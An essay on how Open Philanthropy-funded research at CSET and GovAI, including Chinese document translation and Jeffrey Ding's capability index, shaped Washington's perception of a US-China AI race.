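# Research on Chinese AI funded by effective altruist donors, and its effect on Washington's sense of an AI race

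## Why effective altruist donors paid for research on Chinese AI

Since about 2018, much of the English-language research on Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) that US officials read has come from a few institutions funded by Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy has its roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of the movement's donors prioritize risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's funding for research on Chinese AI went mainly to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, and to researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford.

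People who follow this research disagree about how it affected the idea of an AI race, the belief that the United States and China are competing to reach AI superiority first and that the loser will suffer a lasting disadvantage. The question is awkward for the donors, because such a race was among the dangers they wanted to reduce. They did not start the talk of a race in Washington, which began before CSET existed, and much of it went back to one Chinese government document.

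### China's 2017 plan and the alarm in Washington

On July 20, 2017, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) made the text available in English by August 1. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and tied it to national security, economic growth, an aging population and better public services. It set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, including a target size in yuan for the AI industry at each date.

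The drafters claimed that China led the world in voice and visual recognition and ranked second in scientific papers and patents. But they acknowledged that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top AI talent was "far from meeting demand".

In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) drew different lessons from the plan they had just translated. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, compared it to a list for Santa because it contained many wishes but, apart from spending money, few ways to achieve them. He thought the plan shouldn't be dismissed as paperwork, but he didn't see it as a bid for world domination either, since Chinese leaders mostly had domestic problems in mind, such as the cost of healthcare. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster expected private companies to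 matter more than state planners. Elsa Kania was the most concerned of the four. She thought China might surpass the United States, and that its armed forces would benefit through military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernization.

Most of this nuance was gone by the autumn. On November 1, 2017, Eric Schmidt spoke at a summit held by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He was then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of an advisory board to the Pentagon. He said he had read the plan and that it was "pretty simple". Here is his paraphrase, from the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), beside the goals that the State Council set.

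| Date | The State Council's goal | Core AI industry | Schmidt's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Overall AI technology and applications in step with advanced world levels | over 150 billion yuan | China "will have caught up" |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | over 400 billion yuan | China "will be better than us" |
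| 2030 | World-leading theories, technologies and applications, and the world's primary AI innovation center | over 1 trillion yuan | China "will dominate the industries of AI" |

Schmidt's paraphrase of the plan's goal for 2020 is fair, but his version of the 2025 goal overstates it by turning "some technologies" into the whole field. He compared the moment to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into creating NASA, and called for a national strategy, more money for basic research and easier immigration for AI talent. His own forecast was milder than his summary of the plan. Asked by an audience member about the next five years, he said he assumed the American lead would last that long, though the two countries might be level by the end.

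People repeated the paraphrase more than the forecast. *Our Artificial Intelligence 'Sputnik Moment' Is Now* (Clark, 2017) reported the same day that the speech had reminded Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, of Nikita Khrushchev promising to bury the West. *Google*, a Washington Examiner news story about the speech, attributed the plan to "dominate" AI to China's military, although it came from the State Council, the civilian government. In December, a commentator in CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) said China had announced that it would lead the world by 2025, five years earlier than the State Council's date.

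When the first donor-funded researchers began publishing on China in 2018, these people in Washington were right about the direction of China's ambitions but overestimated how quickly it would achieve them. They also gave little attention to the gaps that the Chinese government itself had listed.

### The donors and their theory of giving

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it reported giving more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI was a modest part of its early giving, and in 2019 it still spent less on AI risk than on global health or scientific research.

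Open Philanthropy was interested in what it called transformative AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, defined this in a late 2020 essay, *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, as software with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution had. He acknowledged that nobody knew which policies would make such a technology turn out well. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, or might increase it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards.

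He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Muehlhauser's example is a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, for an average of 40 units. If half of that 40 percent were instead a chance of producing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to zero and the grant would not be worth making.

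Open Philanthropy leaned toward research, training and advice over campaigns for particular laws. Muehlhauser classed the CSET grants as support for better-informed advice to governments, on matters "such as great power technology competition". Advice commits the donor to no policy, but it avoids uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm only if better information reliably leads to better decisions. An accurate report on a rival's progress can still push a government into a worse decision.

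GovAI came first. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded it in 2018 inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it absorbed the work of earlier groups at Yale and Oxford. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe (2018) counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, and noted that the parent institute had just received £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy. GovAI says it left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* puts Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI itself at nearly $3 million by July 2022, with smaller sums from two other effective altruist funders.

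GovAI studied China from its first year, when Jeffrey Ding's report on Chinese AI strategy came out. Ding, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner also published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on the dangers of treating AI as an arms race with China. Toner, who had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy, spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, learning Mandarin and studying Chinese AI companies and laboratories. She then helped to set up CSET.

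### The 2019 grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) describes this as the funder's largest grant up to then, and Georgetown University announced CSET as the largest center in the country for AI and policy. Open Philanthropy explains its reasoning, which is based on an argument by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019).

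In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), Danzig accepted that the American military had reasons to seek technological superiority over every possible adversary, but he argued that superiority is not the same as security. Superiority is usually justified as a way to deter attacks, and deterrence does not prevent accidents. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to countries that spend less on safety, so each advance by the leader adds to the number of complex and opaque systems in the world and the ways they can interact. Danzig expected progress toward superiority to increase the risk of losing control, and he thought that keeping "humans in the loop" would help little, and less over time. He wanted the Pentagon to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to planning for accidents. His most difficult proposal was that the United States work with its opponents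 on shared controls, agreed reporting and treaties, because an AI system or a pathogen that escaped in another country could do its damage in America.

Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about Danzig's report, and on the grant page it adopted the report's central claim that security officials "are often overly focused on technological superiority". It placed the worst risks of advanced AI under two of Danzig's headings: accidents, and "emergent effects", which are properties of a whole system that none of its parts has alone. Emergent effects included arms-race dynamics and first strikes by a country afraid of losing its weapons if it waited. In its view, a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these risks much worse. The donors expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and they wanted officials to have advisers who took such risks seriously before that happened.

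The plan depended on officials listening, and many of the founders had worked in government. Jason Matheny, the first director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy also believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at the lowest cost, and cited his years in global health. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology. Dewey Murdick, who ran data science, had worked for Matheny's former agency and the Department of Homeland Security. Other founders came from the Pentagon, the federal courts and academic cybersecurity, and Toner came from Open Philanthropy. The team was an unusual mix of people who had spent their careers watching foreign rivals and people who were mainly worried about the technology.

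The group of people involved has stayed small. GovAI lists Danzig as an affiliate, and its board includes both Ding and Toner, who now runs CSET. Agreement among them is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

Open Philanthropy published four reservations about the grant:

- Useful advice on emerging technology is hard to give, and the grant might come too early.
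- By drawing attention to the link between security and AI, CSET could bring on premature and harmful regulation.
- The case leaned heavily on Matheny, and the funder would have to reconsider its support if he left.
- Any new organization runs into trouble that its founders did not foresee.

The funder's reservations do not include the chance that CSET's own research would feed a race, although the funder had named arms-race dynamics as a danger a few paragraphs earlier. The second reservation comes close, since it describes a think tank drawing officials' attention to something and the officials overreacting, but the overreaction the donors feared was regulation. They did not mention the other obvious possibility, that officials would read careful work on Chinese AI and conclude that they must move faster.

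The page mentions China only in staff biographies. But one of CSET's stated goals was to assess technology "in countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", and in 2019 the country of most interest to Washington was clearly China.

Matheny left for a post in the Biden administration in 2021, which was the risk named in the funder's third reservation. Open Philanthropy still increased its support. According to its own listing, it gave another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August. With the original $55 million, that makes about $102 million. CSET described the August increase as $42 million and the total as more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By that August, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, with Murdick as director.

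### Did the funders care about China?

Jordan Schneider, who has run the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk since 2017, thinks the donors came to the subject late and only because of Jason Matheny. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), he told Toner that CSET "only exists because of" Matheny. He said the security risks of China's rapid progress in AI had been "completely off the radar for these funders" until someone they trusted persuaded them. Schneider had spent years making a similar case, but people thought it too far out, and some asked whether talking about competition with China would accelerate the race.

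Schneider offered this as a theory, and it is probably about half right. It fits well with the grant page, which barely mentions China. But the donors already knew about Chinese AI. Open Philanthropy was funding GovAI when Ding's report on China appeared there, and its former analyst was in Beijing in the year before the grant. Matheny seems to have added the idea that the subject belonged in a national security institution in Washington. Toner did not dispute the theory, and her memory of 2017 is close to it. People in AI would give her technical reasons why there was no race with China, and she had to explain that American security officials were already turning toward competition with China in general, with AI as one small part of it.

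The funder's list of reservations omits the worry that Schneider remembers hearing and plainly found exasperating. Since Schneider heard it, people around the donors had thought of it.

CSET was cautious in its early public statements. In mid-2019 Toner testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to examine the risks of dealing with China. As she told Wiblin and Harris soon afterwards, her main message was that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that the commission would go wrong if it treated AI as a widget to keep inside American borders. She suggested replacing the word "AI" with "advanced statistics" and checking whether the sentence still made sense. She also thought it was premature to talk of an arms race. Her argument is a good one for algorithms and published research, which anyone can download, but it applies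 much less to chips, which are physical goods that a government can stop at a port.

### Strength, aims and response

Arguments about the AI race tend to combine three separate questions: how strong China is in AI, what its government is trying to do with it, and what the United States should do about it. The same evidence can be reassuring on one question and worrying on another. The analysis that Creemers and colleagues published with their translation of the 2017 plan described missing chips, a shortage of talent and a lack of original results, which would reassure a reader who feared that China had already caught up. The same reader would probably become more worried about China's aims, because its government had set a date for world leadership and had a policy of passing civilian advances to the military. Neither finding determines how the United States should respond. Schmidt looked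 at China's ambitions and wanted research money and visas, while Danzig looked at many militaries seeking superiority and wanted, among other things, joint safeguards with opponents.

Research inflates the sense of an AI race when it leaves officials more alarmed than the evidence warrants, and tempers it when it brings exaggerated alarm down to what the evidence supports. An alarming finding that later proves right does not count as inflation, and a reassuring one that proves wrong does not count as tempering, whatever the author intended.

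The response is harder to judge because there is no fact to check it against. A fair test is whether the research left officials thinking they had no choice but to outrun China, or kept other choices in view. This matters even where the estimates of Chinese strength are sound. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the perception of a race was a greater danger to each country than falling behind, because it would tempt everyone to rush out unsafe systems.

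Both verdicts also depend on what officials already believed and what information reached them. Creemers and colleagues kept the weaknesses in their translation of the 2017 plan, but three months later Washington had a version without them. A low estimate of Chinese spending has no moderating effect if nobody in government believed the high one, or if speechwriters still use the high one.

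## Translating Chinese documents for Washington readers

Most people in Congress and the Pentagon can't read Chinese, so they usually learn about Beijing's plans from a translation or from someone paraphrasing one, as Schmidt did in 2017. Since 2019, CSET has translated Chinese plans, budgets, standards and military documents into English and made them free to download.

### CSET's translation desk

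Ben Murphy runs the program. According to his CSET staff profile, he spent 14 years at the CIA, at various times as a linguist, analyst, editor, instructor and translation manager. Like William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, he learned the trade in government. The program's translations look like something an intelligence agency would want, with careful text and a clear account of where it came from.

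An outside contractor, Etcetera Language Group, translates the documents, and Murphy edits the translations. CSET adds a cover page with a short summary, the title in both languages, the issuing body, and links to the Chinese text and an archived copy. This page also helps readers judge how much weight a source deserves. For example, *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) is an interview with a prominent AI scientist for a Chinese financial news site, and CSET told its readers that the site belongs to a state press agency aimed at Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan, the Chinese diaspora and foreigners with ties to China.

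The translators leave Chinese characters in brackets after terms that carry special meaning, and they explain slogans in footnotes. The State Council's (2025) "AI+" policy for spreading AI through the economy refers to "good houses", which would puzzle most Americans. The translators explain that the phrase means safe, comfortable, environmentally friendly housing with smart appliances. CSET published that translation 29 days after the Chinese government released the policy, while the translation of the interview took 17 days.

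CSET numbers its translation files, which gives a fair idea of the program's size. A Beijing city plan from September 2024 is number 599, and the AI+ policy from September 2025 is number 652. At about one translation a week, the catalog probably holds around 700 documents by late 2026.

The glossary may be the more useful product. Murphy's *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary* is a public spreadsheet of more than 15,000 terms, with English translations, pronunciations, his notes and the date he last changed each entry. (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's public data arm.) The entries range from missile systems and the chemistry of vitamin C to a state investment fund in the small Xinjiang city of Aral. Murphy marks translations he is unsure of as tentative, and his only note on one obscure project is "CAS thing", meaning that it belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences.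 Researchers benefit mostly from the dull entries, because a fund or laboratory that appears under three English names in three reports looks like three organizations.

Readers have some say in what CSET translates, since they can use a public form to request documents that aren't in the catalog, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (Murphy et al., 2022). Most of the documents in the catalog are official. Early on, CSET translated a scheme for recruiting foreign scientists, an announcement of four new AI pilot zones, and the membership list of a ministry's AI expert group, to which it added notes on each member. For readers interested in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), CSET translated one of the most detailed local plans for military-civil fusion and a document in which, according to CSET, the defense industry agency identified emerging technologies of interest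 to the military. CSET also regularly translates documents on standards, such as the industry ministry (MIIT)'s *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), on how China should write its technical standards for AI.

CSET's translations have readers well outside the donors' circle. *Data Projects*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, directs people to them and to CSET's tracker of Chinese government budgets.

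### Who else translates, and who pays

Open Philanthropy's grants funded CSET's translations, but the most influential translation in this story did not depend on the 2019 grant. Creemers and colleagues published an English version of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) 17 months before CSET opened. They did it through DigiChina, a project that began at the think tank New America and is now at Stanford University. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs also translated the plan. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* is a translated briefing, which is a better guide than a plan to what advisers were telling the leadership.

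Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, is a much smaller operation that uses different sources. Ding translates what Chinese people in the field write about AI. TechNode's *US vs China AI asymmetries with Jeffrey Ding*, a podcast episode, introduces the project as an attempt to fix an imbalance in which Chinese engineers keep up with what Americans write, but few Americans can keep up with what is written in Chinese. The newsletter's connection to effective altruism is that Ding was the China lead at GovAI. He also drew on the same reading for his own estimates of how strong China is.

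Other foundations paid for Interpret: China, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a large Washington think tank, set up in February 2022. CSIS names the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York as the project's backers. Its published criteria for choosing documents include how widely people cite a document and whether it offers "insight into the spectrum of debate". The second criterion will lead CSIS to look for Chinese writers who disagree with one another. The project reached 200 translations in about a year, and Moriyasu (2023), in *U.S. translation project opens window on China's ambitions, fears*, reported that CSIS hoped better understanding would help to avoid an "escalation spiral", an aim much like that of the donors behind CSET.

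The Center for Strategic Translation, led by the essayist Tanner Greer, is part of the American Governance Foundation, which also publishes the magazine Palladium. Its staff argue that outsiders now have to rely mostly on published texts because archives are closing and Chinese officials no longer grant interviews. Palladium's *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022) supports this argument by pointing to the Cold War, when China watchers worked from published texts because they had little else. CSIS took its model from the American study of Soviet leaders in the same period.

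Greer's Center for Strategic Translation concentrates on the language of the Communist Party, while Murphy's glossary is strongest on technology. The center's *Key Core Technologies* explains that Chinese leaders use this grand-sounding phrase most often for things that Chinese firms cannot make, or can make only with foreign parts or expertise. An American who reads the phrase without the note could easily mistake an admission of dependence for a boast.

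### The phrase 通用人工智能

Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both safety and security, so even a careful translator has to choose between them. In August 2017 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, complained on the online forum LessWrong that Creemers and colleagues had written "security" every time in the part of the 2017 plan on supervising AI. In his own version, the State Council calls for an "AI safety supervision and evaluation system". He was also puzzled by a mention of "robot alienation". The Chinese word usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, but he guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien values. Another commenter passed on the suggestion that they meant people losing their jobs to robots. CSET's translators now translate *anquan* as "safety", "security" or both, and tell readers that they made the choice.

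The phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) is harder to translate. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "all-purpose". A translator can write "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which in English means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe a chatbot that writes both poems and code. A plan to support general-purpose AI sounds like ordinary industrial policy, but if the translator chooses "AGI", the same plan sounds like China is entering a race to build human-level AI.

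English versions of one Beijing policy translate its key term in different ways. On May 30, 2023, the city announced measures to promote 通用人工智能, mainly by finding computing power and data for companies that build large models. China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023) uses "general AI", and Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, written for GovAI, uses "general artificial intelligence". The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) used "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" on its English website, and CSET keeps that wording in AGORA, its database of AI laws, where the entry is titled *Measures for Promoting Innovation and Development of Artificial General Intelligence in Beijing*. A later city plan, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+"* (2024), mentions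 the same measures, but CSET's translation of that plan uses "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence". Someone who searched both AGORA and CSET's translations could reasonably conclude that Beijing had one policy on AGI and another on general-purpose AI.

CSET's own analysts have changed their position on how to translate the term. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) rejected "AGI" as a translation. They thought it had become so closely associated with human intelligence, consciousness and morality that it would lead analysts to overlook Chinese research on other kinds of capable machine. They preferred "general AI", which follows the Chinese word order. Based on hundreds of documents, they concluded that Chinese writers meant a search for more broadly capable AI, which might be weaker than human intelligence, comparable to it or stronger.

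In a footnote to Yuan's interview, dated January 2025, the translators cite that report and explain that they write "general purpose AI" because Chinese authors usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI", without the resemblance to human cognition that "AGI" implies. That same month, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) used "general artificial intelligence (GAI)" in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* and defined it as the point at which computers reach or exceed human skills at most or all tasks. CSET's one-page summary *China's Cognitive AI Research* has "General Purpose AI" in its title and "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" in its first sentence.

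By November 2025 the two lead analysts, Hannas and Chang, had reversed themselves. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, Kuo's interview with them for The Diplomat, they called the supposed difference between "AGI" and the Chinese phrase a myth and said, "Both sides are talking the same endgame." Their team had by then studied thousands of Chinese documents, in which writers often put "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese phrase. Hannas and Chang also noted that the researcher Pei Wang had proposed the phrase for the same idea that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularizing in English as AGI.

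They may have been right both times. ChatGPT came out about four months after the 2022 report, and since then Chinese writers have had good reason to adopt the English abbreviation as well as the idea. If so, the translators' default rests on an analysis that its lead authors have given up. But a survey of thousands of documents mixes scientists with officials, who could easily mean different things by the same words.

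Yuan's interview with the scientist Zhu is a good argument against any fixed rule for translating 通用人工智能. Zhu told Yuan that such a system must be able to complete unlimited tasks, find its own tasks and make decisions based on its own values, and he has designed a test for it inspired by the way psychologists test human infants. This is much closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot, yet CSET's translators wrote "general purpose AI" for him as well. Military writers sometimes make the meaning clear. The article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng that a volunteer translated into English in *PLA Daily Translation* has the letters "AGI" in its Chinese headline and is about AI on a par with human intelligence.

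Official statements are harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior leaders, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. Heide, who read this as a real change in policy, notes that the state-run Economic Daily then defined the term as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition describes something more capable than a chatbot but doesn't require human-level ability. An analyst in China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation journal, saw a consistent pursuit of AGI from the 2017 plan to the AI+ policy. But the numerical targets that open the AI+ policy are for adoption, with smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

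The argument resumed in March 2026 with the new Five-Year Plan, the government's main planning document. A LessWrong post was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The Chinese clause is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, roughly "explore paths for developing general AI". "Declares" is too strong whether the translator writes "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", because the clause is half a sentence in a 140-page plan and "explore" is a mild verb. One commenter objected that the phrase means general-purpose AI and was nothing new. The reply was that a Five-Year Plan commits state resources in a way the 2017 plan did not, which is a better reason to take the clause seriously than anything in its wording.

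"General AI" with the characters beside it is probably the best default for government plans because it adds nothing to what the drafters wrote, though it will understate the ambitions of people like Zhu. Whether Beijing is really trying to build human-level AI is a separate dispute, and CSET is active on one side of it. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), CSET credits one of its teams with "raising the banner" about China's "aggressive pursuit" of AGI, while its translators still write "general purpose".

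### Rumor, text and selection

Supporters of translation say that making a text available dispels rumors, and there is some evidence for this. In February 2018, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich 2018) used the translated plan to answer unfounded reports that China had already passed the United States, and worked through what would be hard for Beijing to achieve. But the same translation had not stopped Schmidt's version from spreading, since a translation helps only people who check it.

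Independent translations also let Washington readers check the Chinese government's English. When the Party set out its priorities for 2026 to 2030, the state news agency Xinhua issued an English text that, in Murphy's opinion, "glosses over much of the nuance". CSET responded with its own heavily annotated translation, *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). But official English is sometimes more alarming than CSET's. In translating the 2023 Beijing measures, the city government used "AGI" where CSET used "general purpose".

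The objection to translation is that a collection of accurate texts can still mislead if translators choose ambitious plans and pass over complaints and failures. The 2022 *Translation Snapshot* seems to be a clear example. Murphy's team picked CSET's most noteworthy translations of Chinese technology strategies, and all six are statements of intent: the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, two older strategies, and three spinoffs from five-year plans. One spinoff, on big data, belongs to the 14th plan, and CSET notes that it contains very few numerical targets. The other two come from the 13th plan, for 2016 to 2020, and CSET translated them in December 2019 and January 2020, when most of the period was over. By then, readers might have preferred a report on whether China had met the targets.

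The 2026 output is similar in kind, if less martial. In the middle of the year CSET's *Reports*, its publications page, listed seven translations, and every one was a government document:

- an electronics industry plan, meant to protect both export markets and supply chains at home
- a draft policy on datasets for training industrial AI, and a plan to make data more available across several industries
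- a plan for AI in education
- a list of 67 technologies that the government wants to commercialize first
- a national safety and security standard for generative AI
- a draft regulation requiring ethics reviews of AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion

The list includes no complaints or post-mortems, but its last two items are restraints on Chinese developers. An official who read all seven items would come away thinking mostly about data and schools.

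CSET has also translated plenty of Chinese self-criticism. In May 2022 it published *Chokepoints*, the first English version of a 2018 series in a state-run newspaper on 35 technologies that China had to import. That was a four-year delay, but CSET took almost seven years to translate Made in China 2025, the industrial strategy that alarmed Washington most. A rival could also use the list of 35 to decide what to withhold from China. In Yuan's interview, Zhu complains that the rush of Chinese companies into large models in 2023 produced imitations and wasted resources. Even the Party, in its proposal for 2026 to 2030, concedes that demand is too weak, that the countryside lags and that jobs and incomes are under pressure.

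So the charge is half right. The translations do describe China's weaknesses, often within the ambitious plans themselves. But they seldom report results, because most are of official documents, and governments everywhere publish more plans than audits. The collection is therefore a good source on what China's government is trying to do, but readers who use it to judge China's strength will tend to overestimate it. The request form may add to this bias if most people who use it are already worried about China, though that is a guess.

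Other sources fill part of the gap. CSIS deliberately looks for disagreement, and Ding's newsletter includes people in the field discussing their own industry. CSET's *ETO Scout* (2023) compiles and summarizes Chinese news and commentary on science and technology. But a congressional aide with a free afternoon will probably still read the plan instead.

Cost is no longer much of a reason to leave Chinese documents untranslated. In 2026 the newsletter Sinocism shared *China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, the complete text in Chinese and English, translated by the AI model Claude. Readers can now get even an obscure provincial audit in English within minutes, provided they know it exists.

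## Jeffrey Ding's measurements of Chinese AI strength

American readers could learn from translated plans what the Chinese government wanted, but not how close it was to getting it. Jeffrey Ding, a University of Iowa graduate at Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship, tried to measure its progress. He led GovAI's work on China while writing his ChinAI newsletter. Since 2018 he has argued that Americans exaggerate China's strength in AI, though his main reason has changed.

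### The 2018 index

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) disputed four beliefs that he considered myths: that China's AI planning began with the State Council's 2017 plan, that Beijing directs everything from the top, that China is winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discusses AI ethics and safety. The belief that China was winning had already reached the White House. Ding noted that a National Security Council memo about 5G phone networks referred to China winning the "algorithm battles".

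Ding built an index to compare countries' AI capabilities. He took four drivers of AI progress (chips, data, research and the commercial industry) and looked for figures that he could express as shares of the world total. He averaged the figures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers equally. A country's score out of 100 is therefore a rough estimate of its share of the world's AI capability.

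| Driver | Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip, 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research | Presentations at the AAAI conference, a leading AI meeting, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
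| Commercial | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
| Commercial | Equity funding for AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |
| Index | Average of the four driver averages | 17 | 33 |

Ding's arithmetic is right. China's scores on the four drivers are 5.8, 20, 16.8 and 25.9, which average 17.1. The American scores are 46.2, 5.5, 37.3 and 41.1, which average 32.5. China led only in data, which Ding measured by counting phone users because he couldn't find an American figure to compare with the estimates of China's share of the world's data.

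Ding pointed out that AI experts disagreed widely about how much each driver should count. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought China's lead in data would outweigh everything else. Ding calculated that data would have to matter "over four times" as much as each of the other drivers for China to draw level with the United States. If the other three drivers each have a weight of 1 and data has a weight of *w*, China's total is 48.5 + 20*w* and the American total is 124.6 + 5.5*w*, and the two are equal when *w* is about 5.2. Data would then make up about 64 percent of the index, a large share for a driver measured by counting phones.

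The American lead over China is fairly safe, but its size depends on which drivers and measures are counted. Without hardware, China scores 21 and the United States 28. Without data, they score 16 and 42. For the commercial driver, Ding averaged China's 6.6 percent of the world's investment in AI companies over five years, its 48 percent of startup funding in 2017, and its 23 percent of AI companies. Using only the 2017 figure would give China 23 and the United States 32, raising China's score from half of the American score to about 70 percent.

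Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to pay more attention to the relative sizes than to the numbers. It gave chips no more weight than phone users, which in hindsight is its oddest feature. Ding suspected that chips would be China's hardest problem. None of the ten leading Chinese chip companies specialized in the graphics processors that researchers use to train AI systems, and he thought that catching up might "take a long time, if it happens at all".

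Ding was fairly relaxed about China's aims. He thought its main motive was economic growth, since it had an aging workforce and targets to meet. Chinese academic writing on military AI was mostly abstract, and much of it was about DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But he acknowledged that armed forces don't publish their most sensitive work, and that AI could still transform how China fights.

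### The June 2019 hearing

Ding made the argument in Washington at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), where Toner also testified. The third AI witness, Elsa Kania, held a post at CNAS and a fellowship at CSET. All three therefore worked at least part-time for an institution that Open Philanthropy was funding. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* listed Ding as one of its own.

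Ding complained of an "AI abstraction problem". People used "AI" for anything from mathematics to drone swarms, so their comparisons of countries meant little. His best example was a House subcommittee's warning in 2018 that China's growing investment in AI threatened American leadership. The subcommittee's only evidence was China's spending on research and development of every kind.

He accepted most of the impressive Chinese totals and then asked about quality:

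- China's patent office received more first filings for AI patents than any other. But applicants went on to file only 4 percent of them in another country, compared with 32 percent for the United States and 40 percent for Japan.
- China had published more AI papers than the United States every year since 2006. But researchers cited Chinese papers from 2016 15 percent less than the world average, and American papers 83 percent more.
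- China had half as many AI practitioners as the United States, which put it second in the world, but only 2 percent of the top experts, against 41 percent for the United States.
- Chinese startups had attracted more money than American ones in 2017. But the main developers of 66 percent of the world's open-source AI software were in the United States and only 13 percent were in China, according to a Chinese government white paper.

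Ding had labeled the figures on practitioners "AI experts" in his 2018 index. He was right to relabel them, though using the narrower count of experts lowers China's score only slightly, from 17 to 16.

Ding conceded that China was ahead in facial recognition, with 900 patents in 2017 against fewer than 150 in the United States. His evidence was weakest on weapons. He said the United States had filed seven times as many military patents related to AI as China, based on an unpublished dissertation covering 2003 to 2015. That period ended two years before the State Council's plan, and, as Kania pointed out at the hearing, patents are a poor guide to an army that keeps secrets. She and Ding agreed that their views didn't really conflict, because he was measuring current strength while she was studying what the PLA wanted to do.

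Ding advised the government to avoid hasty industrial policy, help American inventions reach the market, and stop organizing policy around supremacy over China. He wanted it to concentrate on reducing the risk of "accidents and emergent effects", the two headings that Open Philanthropy had borrowed from Danzig for the CSET grant.

The commissioners were polite and challenged none of Ding's specific numbers, but they were not very reassured. James Talent, a former senator, got Ding to agree that military AI was "a big deal", then raised the danger that China would let Americans develop the technology and then steal it. Michael McDevitt asked what the United States could learn from its response to Sputnik. Ding answered that Americans had probably overestimated Soviet technology in 1957, and that their reaction, though it produced DARPA, may have raised the risk of war.

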